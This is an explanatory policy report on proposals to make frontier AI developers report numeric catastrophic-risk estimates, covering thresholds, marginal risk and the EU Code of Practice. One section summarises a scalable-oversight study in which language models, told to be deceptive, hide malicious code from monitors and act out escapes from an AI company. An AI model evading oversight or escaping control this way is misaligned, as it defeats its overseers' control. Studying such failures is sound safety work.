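# Requiring Frontier AI Developers to Report Numeric Estimates of Catastrophic Risk

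## What would a developer have to report, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers are the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers, policy groups and lawmakers want developers to report the numeric probability that their models will cause a catastrophe. US state laws roughly define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The concerns of those who want these estimates include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons built with a model's guidance, and models that escape human control. The EU and some US states already require developers to assess such risks, but don't require them to give a probability.

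### Risk and the numeric estimate

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts this definition from an international safety standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that general business standards define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. The narrower definition is the useful one for catastrophes.

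A developer can express probability and severity in words ("unlikely", "severe"), in bands (1 to 5 percent, 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or in exact figures. A numeric risk estimate is a stated probability, range or distribution for a defined harm over a defined period. An invented example:

"We estimate a 0.3 percent probability (90 percent interval: 0.05 to 2 percent) that, within 12 months of the public release of Model X, at least one cyberattack that would not have succeeded without the model will cause more than $1 billion in damage."

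The event is a cyberattack, the severity is more than $1 billion, and the period is 12 months. The words "would not have succeeded without the model" specify the model's causal role, and the interval shows how unsure the estimators are. Changing any of these would change the figure. Koessler and colleagues think a year may suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year estimate would leave out much of that danger. They also suggest counting harm anywhere in the world, since developers sell their services globally. For causation, they start from the legal "but-for" test (whether the harm would have occurred without the model) and suggest that an estimate might cover only direct effects. It would then include harm from a criminal who uses the model, but not harm to a worker whom the model displaces.

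The invented sentence also covers only one level of severity. A fuller report would give probabilities for several levels, such as more than 50 deaths, more than 1,000 and more than 100,000. Regulators who limit deaths in other industries mostly use such a series, which they can plot as a curve of frequency against number of deaths.

### Marginal risk

The example counts only attacks that depend on the model, so it estimates marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a world without it. If the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack in a given year is 2 percent without Model X and 2.3 percent with it, the total risk is 2.3 percent and the marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and they want it stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more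 deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the same idea as a formula. For each route to harm, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. The marginal harm is this product with the model minus the product without it, added up over all routes. With invented figures: 1,000 attempts a year, of which 2 percent succeed at $1 million each, make $20 million. If the model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm is $45 million and the marginal harm $25 million. Anterola and colleagues then scale the result by how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and less for access restricted to vetted customers.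 It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (its learned parameters), because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

However, an expected loss does not determine the probability of a catastrophe. An extra $25 million a year in expected losses could come from many small frauds or from a 2.5 percent annual chance of one billion-dollar disaster.

The meaning of a marginal figure also depends on its baseline, and developers do not agree on one. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. If ten releases in a row each add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk, and developers compare each one only with the model before it, every report will show an increase of 0.3 points even though the total has risen by about 3 points. Koessler and colleagues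 worry that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a cutoff for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Several US laws set the threshold at 10^26. Developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it early, but it is only loosely related to harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

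A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, and most developers build their safety frameworks (their published policies on severe risks) around such thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had met the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released Astra with strengthened protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The threshold announcement rests on test results and a judgment that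 the safeguards suffice, and it gives no probability of harm.

OpenAI's framework does not call for a numeric estimate of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 0 percent on whether a developer expresses its tolerance for every risk as a numeric severity times a numeric probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no likelihood to it. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, in the September 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, comes closer to describing risk because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it also gives no figure. The same model could thus cross OpenAI's High level without triggering DeepMind's threshold.

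A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler and colleagues offer a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A risk threshold can be verbal ("proceed only if the risk is low"), though they found that very uncommon among regulators. A numeric threshold requires someone to estimate the risk and compare it with the limit. Developers find capability thresholds much easier to apply because counting training operations or scoring a hacking test requires no such estimate. But a test score leaves out how many people would want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

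### What a reported number could be for

The least demanding use of these estimates is to inform the public. Any company that releases a frontier model accepts some risk on everyone's behalf. Koessler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Companies now make that choice implicitly. A published estimate, even one accurate only to within an order of magnitude, would give outsiders a specific number to dispute.

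Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society's defences. If a developer reported the reasoning behind its risk estimate along with the number, officials could correct the inputs that the developer had to guess. They could also compare dangers in a common unit and see whether effort was going to the larger ones.

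For now, Koessler and colleagues favour using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then maps the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and finds the capability level at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. Testers then check for that capability. Anterola and colleagues apply a version of this to hacking. They propose that stronger safeguards start when a model's rate of completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network is distinguishable from zero. They use a harm calculation to explain why that event deserves attention, but they insist that the trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed, and that it does not decide whether a company may release a model.

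The most demanding use of a risk estimate is to decide whether to release a model. Other industries most often use risk thresholds for this kind of decision. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company adds safety measures and estimates again before going ahead. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to decide release on their own. They suggest that crossing a threshold could require the company to run further tests or to notify its board or the regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. They also note that tying release to the estimate gives the company a reason to produce a low one.

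### Assessing, quantifying and limiting

A law could require developers to assess risk, to state the result as a number, or to keep that number below a limit, and an argument for one of these duties often doesn't support the others. A developer that studies the danger of cyberattacks and reports it as "moderate" has assessed the risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts either this kind of answer or a numeric one. The developer in the invented example also quantified the risk. It would have met a duty to quantify just as well if its figure had been 30 percent instead of 0.3 percent, and it could still have released the model unless another rule prevented it.

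A limit on the probability of harm requires an estimate of that probability, which in turn requires some assessment of the risk. But a developer can assess risk without estimating a probability, and can estimate one without being held to a limit. Developers already work under capability thresholds, which are limits that don't use probabilities. Someone who doubts that officials can choose a tolerable probability of mass death may still want companies to publish their estimates. Choosing a limit involves value judgments that estimation mostly leaves aside, such as how to weigh lives against benefits and how cautious to be under uncertainty. According to Koessler and colleagues, a limit adds some assurance that companies act on their estimates, and it fixes the standard before anyone has a motive to call a given result acceptable.

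### How other industries state limits, and why AI differs

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure Koessler and colleagues take from 1988 guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) also defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that engineers do not expect during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. The FAA's later guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on calculating the average probability per flight-hour.

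The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the one-in-a-billion limit using accident statistics. If aircraft systems cause one accident in ten, such accidents happen about four times per 10 million flight-hours. The rule's designers wanted to improve on that rate, so they chose a target of fewer than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each condition.

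Koessler and colleagues report two thresholds that the UK nuclear industry uses for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle common in British safety regulation.

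Risk figures depend on what they cover. US launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is close to the sum of the earlier limits. Acceptable risk also varies across industries and countries, and a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

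AI developers have no comparable failure record, such as a count of catastrophes per million hours of use. Even for familiar harms that AI would worsen, the baseline is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues put the world's yearly cybercrime losses at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

Unlike a fatigue crack in an aircraft wing, a criminal with a capable model will look for the weakest target and for a way around the model's safeguards. The probability of harm therefore depends on how many such people there are and what they want, and it changes as they learn.

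Finally, AI systems change much faster than aircraft do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to regulators on the assumption that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and rapidly evolving, and results on the 32-step network attack support that assumption. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did not complete all 32 steps in any of ten attempts, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, completed them in six of ten. Performance also rose by up to 59 percent when testers let models process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. An estimate for an unchanged model can therefore be too low if an attacker uses more tokens than the testers did.

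## Who has proposed requiring numeric estimates, and what does each proposal ask for?

Researchers who want numeric estimates of catastrophic risk direct their proposals mainly at companies. They ask developers to try to produce the estimates and regulators to consider limits, but very few describe a law that would require either. The proposals differ on which harm the estimate should cover, who should see it, and what should happen if it is too high.

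### GovAI's case for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, made the fullest early argument in June 2024. Their subject is risk thresholds, and estimates matter to them because nobody can apply a numeric threshold without an estimate. They give five arguments in favour of risk thresholds.

The proposal's main argument is that risk thresholds could help ensure that companies go ahead only when the risk is acceptable to society, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company that caused it. A risk threshold is defined by the harm itself, in deaths or dollars, whereas limits on compute or capability rely on proxies for harm and can end up restricting a harmless model.

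A common unit would also let companies spend safety money consistently. If a company measures cyber and biological risks in expected deaths, it can hold both to the same level. Without such a unit, its capability thresholds may allow far more risk from one capability than from another. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates would bring this benefit even without a risk limit, so this is the only one of the five arguments that fully supports a reporting requirement alone.

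Two more arguments are that adding a limit makes the company more likely to act on its estimate and less free to decide afterwards that the figure is acceptable.

The remaining argument is that, because AI changes so fast, regulators who prescribe particular safety measures may lock in ones that soon look wrong. If they set a limit on risk instead, each company can find the best way of staying under it. But someone must then check each company's estimate, case by case, which takes effort and expertise. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand the reasoning behind the estimate, for example in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting). They add that regulators may still need to make their own estimates.

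Catastrophic risk from AI is hard to estimate. AI has caused few serious incidents so far, so estimators must rely on models and expert judgment, which work poorly for rare, extreme events and for dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers also have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds, though they think better methods and data on near misses and small-scale harm might help.

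Another objection is that AI models, like electricity, have so many uses that no supplier could foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that this problem already arises in tort and criminal law, which require more than causation for liability. Regulators could likewise specify which effects count. Koessler and colleagues think the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer stands between the model and the harm.

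The incentive to produce a low estimate is harder to counter. Estimating involves so much judgment that a company can reach the result it wants and still look plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the figures, or require companies to use more, and more varied, outside assessors. Companies could also ask different people about the ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release of a biological weapon, instead of asking one person for the risk of an attack. This would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total, but the company would still choose the assessors and combine their answers.

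Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which requires valuing human lives and future generations. Because companies already make these choices implicitly, Koessler and colleagues see the difficulty as a reason to start the discussion early. Regulators in other industries have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, copied another industry's limits, or weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for instance, adopted a ratio of benefit to risk of death from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would work poorly for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

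Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk thresholds but rely mainly on the capability thresholds that these help to set. Risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. If a company's estimate suggested that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, the company could still keep that threshold because the capability brings large benefits or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This gives a great deal of discretion to the company, which has the most to gain. If estimates improved, Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but for now they ask regulators only to explore the area, and they encourage companies to start experimenting.

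Schuett and Anderljung later co-wrote *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which gives governments, researchers and civil society seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading a company's whole safety policy from A to F. Two other GovAI researchers, John Halstead and Luca Righetti, have worked on numeric risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Halstead and Righetti's approach as conditional. An example would be estimating how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Such estimates suit the 2024 recommendation because a company can use them to decide in advance which test result should trigger safeguards.

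### Shared tiers and safety margins

Schuett also co-wrote *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with staff of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, and others. The memo draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It proposes that the industry sort AI systems into common tiers by expected harm, with the required safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. Its example is a hypothetical standard under which an 85 percent chance of minor harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm are both acceptable, but a 95 percent chance of minor harm and a 5 percent chance of serious harm are both unacceptable. Under the proposal, a company should not deploy a system that no safeguard could bring down to an acceptable tier.

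The memo asks for numeric estimates only where they would be meaningful. Cybersecurity is the best candidate because it has an established record of incidents, and because small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones and give estimators evidence to learn from. Where estimates are too uncertain, companies would use detailed scenarios, and where scenarios don't work either, they would use capability thresholds. Caputo and colleagues find the severity of some risks, including loss of control, difficult to estimate. The fallback is sensible, but some of the most extreme risks might never get a numeric estimate.

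Caputo and colleagues want a shared standard partly because society accepts the combined risk from all the companies, and figures that each company produces in its own way can't be added up. Under their proposal, companies would repeat the classification from before the main training run until after release. Government AI safety institutes would supply information that developers lack, such as the state of current threats. Caputo and colleagues leave open who should set the limits, an "important political question" that companies currently decide.

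In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, advise companies and governments to have risk assessors quantify both likelihood and impact, and to set limits jointly with outside groups. Their list of risks is wider than most, and includes discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They offer no standard likelihood figures. They warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range, so they recommend a margin of safety. In a hypothetical case where the plausible range for a risk was 0.1 to 5 percent, a company following this advice would not proceed merely because the middle of the range fell below the limit. They would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds and err on the side of safety.

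### SaferAI's case for limits that regulators enforce

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, gives the clearest description of a system in which a regulator uses risk estimates to decide whether a company may deploy a model. The regulator would require developers to model how their systems could cause harm and to estimate the probability and size of that harm, for example in dollars or lives. Independent experts would audit the work. The regulator would then compare the result with a limit it had already set and decide whether to certify the system for deployment.

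They offer this as one possible arrangement and leave the choice to policymakers. They list several questions as unsettled, including whether risk modelling should be mandatory, who should audit it, and whether the results should be public. The regime would work without publication, since only the regulator needs the figure, but outsiders could not then dispute it.

SaferAI argues that numbers let officials set and enforce a definite limit. Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method for producing the estimates and argue that numbers also make forecasts easier to test. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that a model will "significantly" increase cyber losses, but if a company predicts a tenfold increase and losses barely change, reviewers know that something in the estimate was wrong. This argument is strong for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but weaker for biological attacks,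 because many years without an attack are compatible with a wide range of small probabilities. Murray and colleagues note, however, that the absence of recent attacks puts an upper bound on that risk.

A company would also need a way to apply a risk limit in daily work. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) translates the limit into two measurable signals, one for danger (such as a score on a set of hacking tasks) and one for how well the safeguards work. For any given limit, a higher danger score requires stronger safeguards. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also grades companies on the numeric criterion on which OpenAI scored zero.

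To support the proposal, Touzet and colleagues look at how five industries use risk models. In nuclear power, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that older methods had struggled to predict and the new ones were well suited to. This is good evidence that working through the chain of events is useful, but weaker evidence that the resulting probabilities were accurate.

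The same survey also covers an exception, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarine hulls will stay watertight. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. All five industries in the survey combine probabilities with fixed requirements. An aircraft, for example, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining a numeric limit with equally firm guarantees against the most severe AI harms, whose probability, they argue, must be zero. They admit that developers cannot currently give such guarantees, because engineers do not design a model's internal workings piece by piece as they do an aircraft's.

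### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, urged AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", according to the Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). This is the probability, as a percentage, that they will lose control of a superintelligence (a theoretical system that surpasses humans in every respect). Tegmark's own calculations had given a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. His proposal follows a precedent from the first nuclear test in 1945, before which some physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the scientists involved, said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million.

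Of all the proposals, Tegmark's comes closest to asking each company for a single overall probability of disaster. He hopes that a consensus figure from several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. But he did not specify a limit, a body to receive the figure, or a law. The Future of Life Institute has separately proposed tiered legal requirements, including registration, advance approval of a safety plan, and safety cases. A company could meet all of those without stating a probability.

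The term comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper that Tegmark wrote with three of his students. It examines a plan for controlling very capable AI, in which a trusted but weaker system oversees a stronger one. If that works, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees one that is stronger still. The paper calls the overseer the Guard and the system under oversight Houdini, and treats each round as a game that one of them wins. It rates the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between ratings:

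P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the ratings of Guard and Houdini in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a chance of 1 in 11.

To find realistic ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a contest between hiding and detecting malicious code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They then fitted lines that relate skill in each game to a model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Finally, they divided the distance between the first Guard and the last Houdini into n equal steps. Since one failure breaks the chain, the chance that oversight succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

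P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

They tried up to 20 steps and kept the number that gave the best result. When the final system was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, oversight still failed about 90% of the time in three of the games. In the debate game it succeeded about half the time, roughly as often as a judge guessing at random.

These failure rates resemble Tegmark's 90 percent and may be where it came from. Engels and colleagues do not calculate the probability that a real superintelligence escapes, but they propose using the method to estimate it in future, with more realistic tests. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested and that each step is independent of the others. The 400-point gap is just an example,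 and a superintelligence could be much further ahead, in which case the method predicts even higher failure rates. But the games cover only one approach to control, and developers may combine it with others.

Engels and colleagues also show why a single probability is incomplete. If a company faces the same danger repeatedly, at intervals of τ, and each round carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, then the chance of still being in control after time t is

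P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe per round and one round a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops below one half after about six and a half years. If a company reported "10 percent" without stating how often it runs the risk, readers could not calculate the risk over time.

The Compton story, the historical model for the idea, is uncertain. The paper calls it apocryphal and gives Compton's estimate as less than 3 in 100,000, an upper bound about 90 times the odds he gave in 1959.

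### Common limits in more recent work

Several papers from 2026 address how regulators or companies could agree on a limit. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds because a company with a weak trigger for safeguards puts pressure on its competitors to match it. Using a formula for expected harm, they calculated that a developer of a model like Mythos Preview would have to limit effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. They describe most of the inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. They also tried the formula for biological weapons but found too little evidence to support any number. They base a third threshold, for AI that automates AI research, on the observed speed of progress instead of estimated harm.

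Outsiders could already run the hacking test that Anterola and colleagues propose as the trigger. Checking a company's claim that it has restricted access is harder, because auditors would need internal data, such as how often misuse gets past the company's monitoring. No existing body can compel companies to share such data for a common standard. Anterola and colleagues think the EU's code of practice or a successor to California's law could eventually provide that power.

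*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events so that evidence about one updates the probability of the others. It warns that a numeric threshold has little value unless a policy decision depends on it. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as the expected harm over a set period and gives each component of an AI system a share of a total "risk budget". Both papers are mainly about how to set a limit, so they don't specify who should have to report against it.

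*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for regulators to set acceptable failure rates through public deliberation, because neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can legitimately make that choice. International standards bodies would then turn the rates into enforceable technical standards. The proposal covers high-risk uses such as emergency response and medical triage, where failures may be frequent enough to count. The same approach would be difficult to apply to catastrophes from frontier models, which are much rarer.

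### How experts rate mandates

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, surveyed experts on a wider set of policies. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 24 US-based experts considered 11 categories of measures. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. Their confidence in the feasibility of most categories fell over the three rounds.

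The RAND study bears on the question only indirectly, because none of the measures it names as most or least promising is a duty to report a probability. Voluntary numeric estimates resemble the measures the experts preferred, while SaferAI's combination of compulsory modelling, audit and certification resembles those they rated lowest. But the panel was small and answered in January and February 2025, before California passed its frontier AI law. The experts' doubts were also partly about whether Congress would act within five to ten years, rather than whether a mandate would work.

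### The proposals compared

Of the six main proposals in the table, only the one by SaferAI's researchers describes a legal mandate, and they present it as an option. The other five call for voluntary or exploratory use of numeric estimates. The six exclude *Bounding the Black Box*, which proposes binding limits for other kinds of AI risk, and the two papers that deal mainly with method.

| Proposal | Who estimates | What harm | Who receives or checks the figure | What follows | Mandate or voluntary |
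|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues (2024) | Developers; regulators may make their own estimate | Deaths, economic damage or other large-scale harm over a set period | Company decision-makers; possibly the board or a regulator | Helps set capability thresholds and informs release decisions | Voluntary; regulators explore |
| Raman and colleagues (2025) | Developers and governments | Severe harm, including discrimination and economic disruption | Companies, officials and outside groups that set the limits | Limits with a margin of safety | Voluntary or exploratory |
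| Tegmark, in the Guardian (2025) | Each company building superintelligence | Loss of human control | Governments and the public, by implication | A consensus figure builds support for global rules | Voluntary |
| Caputo and colleagues (2025) | Developers, with threat information from government institutes | Expected harm, in numbers where possible | Auditors, regulators and the public | Safeguards fixed for each tier; no deployment if the risk stays too high | Exploratory industry standard |
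| Touzet and colleagues (2025) | Developers | Economic damage or lives, with a probability | Independent auditors, then the regulator | Regulator compares the figure with a preset limit before certifying deployment | Legal mandate, as one option |
| Anterola and colleagues (2026) | Researchers, for now; later with audited company data | Added yearly harm from cyberattacks | Outside auditors; later an oversight body | Helps justify a common trigger for stronger safeguards | Exploratory; enforcement would need a new power |

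## What does the EU Code of Practice require of a risk estimate?

Only SaferAI's researchers described a legal mandate, but the European Union already has a law that partly overlaps with it. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Developers can show that they meet this duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Those who sign the Code commit to estimating the probability of harm, but they may express the estimate in words instead of numbers.

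### The Act, the Code and the signatories

Article 55 of the Act states the duty broadly and leaves most of the method open. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the details and published their final text on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk, and two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under the Code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. The Act also applies to companies that don't sign. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes the alternative for non-signers as complying with the Code's chapters "another way".

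The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI among the European ones. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the most notable company to have declined.

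Many of the 29 will never have to estimate a systemic risk, because the safety chapter applies only to companies whose models pose one. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting say they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations within a few years, including many that are no longer at the frontier.

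### From a scenario to an estimate

Suppose that the developer of Model X, the invented model from the first section, has signed the safety chapter. Every signatory must analyse four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For cyberattack, the developer first writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into a payment network. It then gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and the views of expert panels, and tests the model itself. The tests can include simulated attacks and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help.

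Measure 3.3 requires the developer to model the risk, building on the scenarios and the evidence, with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", but it does not specify which methods. For Model X, a reasonable risk model would trace the attack from the gang's first attempt to the victim's loss and give a quantity or a judgment for each step.

Measure 3.4 covers the result. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm, and the estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Semi-quantitative methods usually score risks on a numbered scale whose points don't stand for particular probabilities. The Code gives three examples of an acceptable estimate:

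- a label, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a pair of labels, "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
- a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, with placeholders where the figures would go

The developer of Model X could therefore report its cyber risk either as "moderate" or as a 0.05 to 2 percent probability of an attack that causes €1 billion to €10 billion in damage. The second answer implies an expected loss of between €500,000 (0.05 percent of €1 billion) and €200 million (2 percent of €10 billion). That range is very wide, but an official who thought the developer had underestimated the number of attackers could say which end was wrong and by roughly how much. With "moderate", the official would first have to find out what the developer meant.

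Even with the numeric example, Measure 3.4 doesn't specify the period that the probability covers or whether the developer should report total or marginal risk, so two companies could fill in the same template and mean different things.

The "state-of-the-art" standard also applies to estimation methods, and it may give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, its best argument for requiring numbers. If specialists came to regard numeric methods such as SaferAI's as the state of the art, the Office could argue that a label alone no longer complies. The Code's recitals support this argument because they call for every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose. A company would reply that the paragraph setting the standard also gives "moderate" as an example of an estimate. Under the current wording, the company has the stronger case. But the recitals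 also make the Code subject to AI Office guidance, so the Office might be able to strengthen its position without a new Code.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The estimate doesn't have to determine whether Model X goes on sale. Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets tiers for each risk and must define them by what a model can do. The definitions may also include risk estimates, the model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyberattack, a developer could define a tier without a probability, based on the 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues propose as a trigger. For a risk outside the four on the fixed list, the developer can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

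The developer writes these criteria itself, and the Code sets no figure for how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the analysis. The Code therefore requires signatories to assess risk and stay within a limit, but not to state a number.

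The developer must still take the estimate into account in its decision and justify how its criteria keep each risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. Overall risk is hard to judge from labels such as "moderate" and "unlikely" because they cannot be added together. If a developer instead puts the yearly chance of a cyber catastrophe at 0.3 percent and the chance of a biological one at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one is at most 0.4 percent.

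Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, safeguards that attackers get around, and errors in the assessment itself. For assessment errors, the Code gives the example of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose earlier estimates proved too low should therefore leave a larger margin next time. This is a modest form of backtesting (comparing past estimates with what then happened), and it works much better with numbers, which Murray and colleagues argue are easier to test than words.

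Some companies' frameworks also let them accept more risk if a competitor releases something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues had worried about this kind of reasoning. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that companies should use such "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

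### What the AI Office receives

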